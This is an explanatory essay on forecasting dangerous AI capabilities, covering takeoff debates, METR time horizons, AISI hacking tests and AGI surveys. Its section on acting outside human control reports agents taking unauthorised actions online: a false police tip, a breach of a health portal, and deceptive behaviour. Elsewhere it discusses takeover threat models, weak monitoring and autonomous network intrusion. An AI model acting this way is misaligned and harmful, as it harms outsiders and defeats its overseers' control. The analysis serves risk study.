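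Two abilities can even be perfectly correlated and still arrive years apart. METR, the non-profit that studied Anthropic's research speed, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, used as a measure of difficulty, and the AI usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential growth in several fields, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

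Suppose the horizon doubles every four months in two fields, but is 100 times shorter in one of them. The weaker ability needs between six and seven doublings to reach the stronger one's current level, which takes a little over two years. If the gap is 1,000-fold, it takes more than three years. The two abilities would still grow at the same rate and be perfectly correlated. If AGI requires every ability and danger requires only one of a few, this delay matters more than the correlation.

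Helen Toner argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (November 2025) that AI's abilities will probably stay very uneven, partly because developers can train models most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. METR's latest tests fit this account. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

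These are only two tasks, and METR's staff judged one of them by their own standards. Particular weaknesses also tend not to last, so a planner shouldn't count on any one of them. Astra, for example, did far better than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. But the evidence as a whole suggests that abilities rise together and reach useful levels at different times. This makes AGI a poor alarm. Dangerous hacking ability could arrive first, because success at hacking is largely checkable, while much of the judgement that a strict definition of AGI requires is not.

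### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden gains

The best-known dispute about sudden jumps in AI abilities is between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano set out his side in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, and the two debated the question at length in writing in 2021.

Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in ability once a system's general reasoning is good enough for it to improve itself or find strategies nobody has prepared for. Weaker systems would give little idea of what such a system can do. He is most confident of this for a machine well above the best human scientists. He thinks the critical level could be lower, perhaps even below human ability, but he is less confident about lower levels. He treats the speed of progress before that level as a separate question, so smooth improvement up to now is compatible with his view, which makes it hard to test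 in advance.

Christiano replies that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one. That one will already be enormously useful, so people will use it, and the world will have changed a great deal by the time the better one arrives. Companies have strong reasons to look for such gains early. A sudden jump would require a nearly useless system to be closely followed by an overwhelmingly powerful one, which he thinks is unusual when many well-funded teams are working on the same problem.

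He also proposed a test, which counts a takeoff as "slow" if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence comes from human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. Evolution never selected for spaceflight. That ability came with a more general one, after a seemingly modest change in the brain. A similar change to an AI system may also produce abilities its developers didn't expect.

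Christiano answers that chimpanzees are bad at science partly because natural selection hardly favored any step towards it, which left large gains for our ancestors to make quickly once conditions changed. AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, so they make such gains as they go. Much human power also comes from knowledge that people accumulated over many thousands of years, which the first humans lacked.

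This reply works well for abilities that companies measure and sell, but it is less reassuring about abilities nobody is aiming for. A company that trains a model hard for programming may also make it good at breaking out of a sandbox, just as evolution produced humans capable of spaceflight without selecting for it. If nobody was testing for that ability, it would seem sudden when someone noticed it.

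Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement they could put in numbers, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. In early 2022, Christiano published a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky one of at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is mild evidence for Yudkowsky's view, favouring it by a factor of about two, but both had thought the result unlikely.

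Gradual progress can still be fast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mother Jones notes that such short timelines are unusual even among people who fear an AI takeover.

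If he is right about the date, his economic test will probably fail. A four-year doubling that ended in 2027 would have started in 2023, and growth since then has been far too slow. His more basic expectation has held up better, since systems well short of a takeover are already speeding up AI research and causing incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. Weaker systems seem able to give warning of what is coming without first transforming the economy, because most businesses take longer to adopt a new model than its developer takes to build the next one.

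### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to replace such arguments with a count of sudden jumps in technological progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, largely complete by 2020, covered 38 technology trends, such as the height of buildings, the range of weapons and the speed of sending messages. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate. If a measure had been improving by one unit a year and suddenly rose by 150, they counted a jump of 150 years.

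The researchers found ten events that clearly produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large jumps. That figure is at best an upper limit, because the researchers looked for trends where people suspected a jump.

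The count suggests that jumps do happen but are not the norm. Whether an advance qualifies as a jump also depends on the measure. In explosive power per kilogram, nuclear weapons were equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. A general in 1945 would have cared far more about power per kilogram, and AI raises the same problem of deciding which measure matters.

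### The argument about emergent abilities

In 2022 many researchers thought they had seen such jumps in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. Nobody could have predicted these successes by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

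In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that abilities can seem to appear suddenly because of how tests are scored. More than 92% of the reported cases on a large collection of tests came from just two scoring methods, one of which gave credit only if the whole answer was exactly right. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic answers with most of the digits correct, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by using a strict enough scoring method.

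The dispute is now mostly over, but it showed that the smooth score was the better guide to what would happen next, since it showed progress while the strict score was stuck near zero. The strict score was often the better guide to how useful the model was, because a sum with even one wrong digit is wrong.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements are now the longest record of whether progress is smooth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported a time horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizon of public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, measured on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers.

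An increase in the horizon from one hour to 27 hours is nearly five doublings. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that increase would have taken 33 months, but it took at most 20. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with about 3.3 at the old pace.

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI progress had become somewhat faster, with no very large jumps. He had seen reasonable arguments for a leap that year. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and he had thought that a horizon of eight hours was possible by that summer. GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

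The evidence for a steady trend also depends on which tasks are used. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured some of the same models again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. November's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between 89 and 131, so it does not show that growth sped up again during 2026.

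Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR's January set included 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses a result with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range covers almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the November pace, so a real jump of a year could go undetected or noise could look like one.

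Companies' release decisions can also create or hide jumps. If a company keeps its best model private for a year, outsiders see a plateau and then a leap. Mowshowitz describes how progress across Anthropic's public models alone could look like a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but looks more like a lasting acceleration when internal models are included.

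The tasks are also tidier than real work, so benchmarks overstate how much AI can do unaided in an office or laboratory. Naam estimated horizons at 80% success from capability scores and compared them with what companies report about their own research. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Performance on real work is still improving quickly, though. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October.

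Whether AI progress looks sudden depends on the scale used to measure it. The Epoch index has risen in a nearly straight line while time horizons have shot upwards, and Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture on different scales. If hours were the true scale of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. But neither scale is the true one, because a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better it is in real-world terms. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a per cent of reliability may matter, while in scientific discovery a method that works one time in fifty could be very valuable.

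### How steady improvement produces sudden success

The way round this problem is to ask about a particular task. Suppose a project has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is

(1 − chance of a mistake)^100.

Suppose also that the AI begins with a 10% chance of a mistake at each step, and that this chance keeps halving.

| Halvings so far | Success at one step | 10-step project | 100-step project |
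|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 3 | 98.75% | 88% | 28% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 94% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 97% | 73% |

In this model, each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of project that the AI finishes half the time, so the halvings correspond to METR's doublings. If the error rate halves every 3.6 months, then in eleven months the AI goes from failing almost every 100-step project to finishing most of them. Over the same period, its success rate on single steps rises from 95% to 99.4%, so someone who followed only that score would think progress was levelling off.

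Real tasks are less regular than the model assumes. Under the model, the 50% horizon should be about three times the 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of almost eleven. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So success spreads across different projects more gradually than the table suggests, though it can still come quickly on any single project. That may be why one OpenAI model never passed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test and a successor passed it in every completed run.

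An ability becomes useful well before it becomes reliable if the AI can keep trying, failure has few consequences and success is easy to recognise. An AI with an 8% chance of finishing a project has about an 81% chance of finishing at least once in 20 independent attempts. The AI needs to be far more dependable if the first failure alerts everyone, as it might in an attempt to seize power. This is a reason to expect some kinds of misuse earlier than a takeover, even if the underlying skills improve at the same rate.

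The example also makes Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views easier to reconcile. A developer who tracks error rates could see steady progress, while the public sees a machine that can now do something it couldn't do last year. Whether the progress gives any warning depends on whether someone measures it and whether outsiders can see the results.

### Results that would change minds

Christiano's view would be hardest to defend if a new model did far better than the trend on many unrelated tasks, without a matching increase in computing power or spending. At the November pace, the 27-hour horizon should grow to about 270 hours by late 2027. A model that reached 270 hours in early 2027, on tasks fixed beforehand and with narrower error margins than today's, would clearly be a jump. The evidence would be stronger still if the previous model had been little help to researchers and the new one could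 replace them.

Another year of smooth benchmarks would be weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expects the break to come later. A long period in which AI did most AI research at least as well as good human scientists, while capabilities stayed close to the old trend, would be much stronger evidence. So would finding that developers had already met the strongest systems' safety problems in weaker systems. But such a period can reassure people only after it has passed without disaster. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extend trends. For this dispute, monitoring would be most informative inside the companies developing AI.

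METR's judgement tasks are an easier way to test whether abilities arrive together. If models begin to design evaluations that METR's staff would use, and improve at this as quickly as they have at coding, then their skill at open-ended work mostly lags behind their skill at checkable work, and AGI may follow soon after the first dangerous abilities. If models can complete coding tasks that take people several weeks but still can't design useful evaluations, a system could become an outstanding hacker years before anyone had reason to call it general.

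## Are systems short of undisputed AGI already dangerous?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already have become an outstanding hacker before becoming AGI. Whether that makes it dangerous depends on three things that are easily confused: what a model can do in a test, what harm people have actually suffered, and whether such harm could grow into a catastrophe. Chin (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treating a model's ability as a hazard that leads to harm only if some event follows, such as the release of a pathogen.

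Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide a rough scale for the harm in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. They called a financial loss of $100 million to $10 billion "severe" and a loss above $100 billion or more than a million deaths "catastrophic". Even the threshold for "catastrophic" is low, since the world economy could absorb a loss of $100 billion.

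### A hardened network

The strongest evidence of ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network with serious security controls. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, this one had no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

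The models received a goal and administrative control of the company's research systems, but no further guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its previous tests.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
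|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get through the network from start to finish, and AISI recorded it doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. Only eight months earlier, the best model had struggled with a much easier network.

Twelve successes in a row leave the true success rate uncertain. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have such a streak about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). More importantly, all the runs attacked the same network, so they show that the models can break into that network consistently but are a sample of one for networks in general.

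Several conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that the public versions have. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest updates. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the researchers explaining that a setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials.

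The lack of defenders probably matters most. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed in a company with a good security team, but not in one that leaves alerts unchecked over the weekend. The simulated network also lacked the careless users and forgotten old machines that give attackers more to exploit in real networks. AISI thinks better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test is only indirect evidence about misuse.

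Results were more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Astra scored higher on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

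Under OpenAI's definition, a model has "Critical" hacking ability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level. AISI's test is good evidence of the second ability, though its target was a simulation. Irregular's results leave more doubt about the first. Since either ability is enough, the rating looks reasonable, but it does not estimate how much damage will follow.

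The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the test network. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, Help Net Security reports. He did not take the test result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

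Testing without safeguards would matter less if criminals could get equally capable models that have none. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Haigh estimates that such models are four to six months behind the leading ones and expects them to reach Astra's level during 2027. His forecast assumes the gap will stay the same despite unusually fast progress. When AISI measured the gap earlier in 2026, it warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the jumps in capability made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

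### What attackers have done

Criminals are already using AI to attack organisations, mostly with weaker tools. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers take software meant for security testing and connect it to cheap open models, or to commercial models through illegal resellers. The attacks have taken down some services and breached some systems. None of the flaws involved was new, but attackers can now work through them more quickly and persistently at low cost.

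Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, drew the same distinction in a November speech. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he expected an unprecedented rise in incidents because AI can now find, at enormous scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years, not because it has invented new ways to attack. So the harm seen so far does not depend on the creative problem-solving that impressed AISI, and it could keep growing even if no model ever improved on Astra.

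AI's role is harder to judge in the theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group. Just after the theft, Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi told The National that he saw no sign the attackers had used AI (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026).

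According to Binance's own report, published on 3 November and covered in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the hacking campaign began in June. In September the attackers posed as recruiters and tricked an employee into installing malware. On 20 October they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' machines. One of those engineers had the permission the attackers needed, and they used it to start the theft nine days later.

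How much AI contributed is disputed. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the hijacked tool the only new element. The fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions did not require a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. Binance co-founder Changpeng Zhao gives AI a larger role. He warns in Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier* that AI can now search code for flaws far more thoroughly than people could, which puts every bank and exchange at risk.

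In the published account of this theft, the attackers got in by deceiving employees. Zhao's point does not fit that account, though he may be right about banks in general. Segal's reading fits it better. In the step that used AI, the tool helped the thieves because Binance had connected it to its engineers' machines. That step is evidence of the tool's power, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than of unusual capability. Without the tool, the attackers might have failed, or they might have found another way from one computer to the next.

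The loss was severe on Saeri and colleagues' scale, but it would have to be about sixteen times as large to count as catastrophic. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion and covered its customers' losses. The theft therefore did very large harm, but it is weak evidence that AI supplied a dangerous ability.

### Biology

AI's abilities in biology are much clearer on written tests than in laboratory work. In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio tested models on practical problems from virologists' work. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities. In a later study by researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, novices with language models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet.

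In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the 153-participant trial described earlier, which again tested novices, this time in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with language models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The model users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate put their advantage at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

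That range includes both a slight handicap and a large benefit. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it used models more than a year older than Astra. The trial is still good evidence that a chatbot did not turn beginners into competent virologists in 2025, but it does not show how much a model helps a trained biologist who is stuck on one step.

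In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards to keep it from helping with biological and other weapons, because the company could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model could help a novice cause severe harm, so their decisions show only that they could no longer rule out the danger with their own tests. The safeguards also make later evidence harder to interpret, because a year without an attack could mean that the models were harmless, that the safeguards worked or that nobody tried.

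Language models are general-purpose, so none of this shows what narrow AI can do. Biological design models are better evidence. Evo, developed by the Arc Institute and Stanford University, learned from the genomes of living things and viruses, and it produces DNA sequences roughly as a chatbot produces text. It cannot plan a project or hold a conversation. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used versions of Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

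These viruses cannot infect people, and Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The experiment shows that a narrow model can design a working virus when the target is small and well understood, but not that such a model could design a dangerous pathogen. Skilled biologists also chose the starting point, filtered the designs and did all the laboratory work.

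Narrow models can also weaken existing safeguards. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. The researchers worked only on computers, without making any of the toxins, and helped the suppliers fix most of the problem before publishing.

A novice could do little with a tool like Evo alone. A general-purpose model might explain how to use it, so the two together could be more dangerous than either one. An expert doesn't need the general-purpose model. The evidence that truly narrow AI is dangerous therefore mainly concerns people who already have most of the skills, and so far it shows only what the tools can do. Chin noted in September 2025 that there were no credible claims that AI had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon.

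### Acting outside human control

AI agents also reached outside organisations other than Hugging Face during training or testing. In August 2026 the NCSC commented on incidents in which advanced models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet, in some cases with "human-like deceptive behaviour". TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts about 30 incidents of unauthorised action that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. Roughly half affected outsiders. Its writer, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, puts the true number of incidents above 80 by his own tally.

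One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. A breach by an OpenAI agent involved an Australian government health portal, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. The direct damage in such cases seems to have been small. The delays are more worrying, because people cannot stop something they do not know about.

The models may not have been defying anyone. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the live internet. A model that attacks a real system because it believes the system is fake is mistaken about where it is. The harm to the victim is about the same either way, but the difference between a mistake and defiance matters a great deal for forecasting a takeover, which would require a system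 to keep going after it knew that people wanted it to stop.

The essay *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, by yrimon, distinguishes locally purposeful models, which pursue a goal within one conversation or task, from globally purposeful ones, whose many copies pursue a shared goal across different users and situations. Training for useful work directly produces local purpose, and yrimon sees no particular reason to expect global purpose to follow quickly. Until it does, people could use some copies to guard against others. The incidents disclosed in 2026 look like models pursuing local goals too far. None of them shows copies in unrelated jobs working together against people. However, yrimon expects shared memory between copies to make that more likely, and customers want shared memory.

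In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) deliberately avoided the concept of AGI and asked what an AI would need to take over. He took six abilities from Nick Bostrom's work and added dangerous goals as a seventh characteristic. The table compares his findings about the models of the time with what has happened since, which helps to judge how far models still are from a takeover.

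| Characteristic | Baum's finding, 2024 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own abilities | Only in particular fields | AI probably speeds up research at Anthropic, with people still choosing the direction |
| Strategising | A major weakness | Long attacks planned from a bare goal, but with no defenders responding |
| Social manipulation | Some ability, mostly in games | A false tip to the police |
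| Hacking | A tool for human hackers | Unaided compromise of a hardened test network |
| Technology research | A tool for human scientists | Major results in mathematics; physical technology still needs people |
| Economic productivity | Limited and unreliable | Astra scores 41.4% on automating long workflows |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear | Unauthorised actions; no known attempt at a full takeover |

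Baum concluded that the models fell well short, especially in strategising. GPT-4 struggled even to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. He expected the risk to stay low, partly because he thought the underlying technology had fundamental limits, and he saw no case for more aggressive regulation unless warning signs appeared. The change in hacking is one of those signs. He had written that models would need further abilities to go from helping human hackers to carrying out operations alone, and in AISI's test they carried out operations alone. But people had set their goal, whereas Baum was concerned about an AI that hacks for its own ends.

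He also put the risk into a simple formula:

risk = P(AI is able to take over) × P(catastrophe, if it is able)

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. In Baum's terms, the first factor is small, but nobody has shown that the second is also small.

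This kind of reassurance can disappear quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first factor (the ability to take over) is 1% and the second (unsafe goals) is 20%, so the risk is 0.2%. If the first rises to 50% and the models' goals are no safer, the risk is 10%. METR found Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples, omitted from the public version, that suggested Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

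METR's conclusion concerned one company's models in July. It does not cover Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

### Whether the best hackers count as narrow

Astra is not narrow AI, even if Greg Brockman is wrong to believe it is AGI. Neither is Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, the first two models to finish AISI's easier network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability increasingly emerging from general gains in autonomy and programming, without specific training. This supports the view that danger is linked to generality, as does the fact that the first serious danger has so far not come from a specialised hacking system.

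But a general-purpose model is not the same as AGI. GPT-5.6 Sol is about as broad as Astra, and it failed in every run. The two differ mainly in how well they perform tasks. So the evidence supports the view that broad training is a good way to produce a dangerous hacking system, but not that such a system has to be AGI.

The implications for claim (a), that no AI catastrophe can happen before AGI, depend on whether Astra counts as AGI. Someone who agrees with Brockman that it does can keep (a), since the most alarming hacking results then came from an AGI. But (a) is then no longer reassuring, because the safe period is already over.

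Someone who agrees with Gary Marcus that Astra is far from AGI will find (a) harder to defend. The usual reason for believing (a) is that weaker systems lack the necessary abilities, but that no longer holds for hacking. A defender of (a) can still point out that breaking into one simulated company is nowhere near a catastrophe, and no test described here refutes that. But this argument depends on how good the defences are, and Horne complains that many British organisations have been "doing tech on the cheap" for decades.

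Claim (b), that only loss of control requires AGI, is somewhat stronger. Its first half, that misuse can become catastrophic without AGI, is plausible but unproven. Attackers using cheap models have caused real disruption, and biological design models show that an ability can be narrow and still potentially hazardous. There is still a large gap between these examples and a million deaths, and nobody has measured it.

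The second half is harder to test. Systems that many people refuse to call AGI have already acted outside human control, so small losses of control don't require AGI, though a catastrophic one might. METR's finding that limited capabilities keep the risk low fits (b) if the missing capabilities are the ones that would make a system general. Baum's list gives that some support, since strategising against intelligent opponents and manipulating people draw on broad knowledge of the world. But the list leaves out most of what people do at work, so a system could acquire every capability on it and still fail a strict test of AGI.

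## How forecasters date the onset of danger

Forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to 2116. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about the pace of progress, but much of it arises because people are forecasting different events, few of which are dangers. If a model can break into a hardened test network before people agree that it is AGI, a date for AGI may be of little help in predicting when the danger starts.

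### Two questions, 69 years apart

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew answers from 2,778 researchers and reused nearly all the questions from its 2022 survey. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They gave a 50% chance by 2116 of "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

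The gap is strange, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the survey asked when occupations could be automated, with the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

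The wording probably changes what people picture. "Every task" is abstract, whereas people asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. It is easy to think of something in a surgeon's day that a machine would get wrong. This explanation is a guess, and AI Impacts has no firm one either.

A newer round of the survey found much the same gap. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% dates had moved to 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The respondents also hadn't seen any of the models released in 2025 and 2026.

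The medians look more exact than they are. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Some respondents gave probabilities only for fixed years within the next few decades, so a date like 2116 depends heavily on the shape of the curve beyond the years they were asked about. The gap between the forecasts is smaller at lower probabilities. In the 2023 survey, high-level machine intelligence reached a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years between the medians.

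### Milestones with stricter rules

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, needs questions that someone can eventually settle. Its more demanding AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, assemble a model car from instructions, average 90% on a broad exam, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. An easier version, for "weak" AGI, leaves out the car and adds an old video game. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They note that Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

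Precise rules make it possible to score a forecast, but they don't ensure that it is relevant to danger. The broad exam includes questions on virology and computer security, but nothing on the Metaculus list tests whether a system could break into a network or solve problems in a real laboratory. Repeated failures by a robot to assemble the car could delay "AGI" for years without reducing the danger from AI.

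The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gave its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions) a definition of AGI based on work. Under this definition, described by Jason Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, AI must outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In spring 2026 the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction for the following year is "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and he counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. It isn't clear how he could grade this one, because he doesn't define AGI.

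The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and defines two of its milestones by whether a company would choose AI or human staff. An "Automated Coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists when the company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human research team and no AI. A third milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

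In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR then published its study of Anthropic. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

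| Event | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AGI under Metaculus's rules | Metaculus users, early 2026 | Median about 2033 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | Median 2042 |
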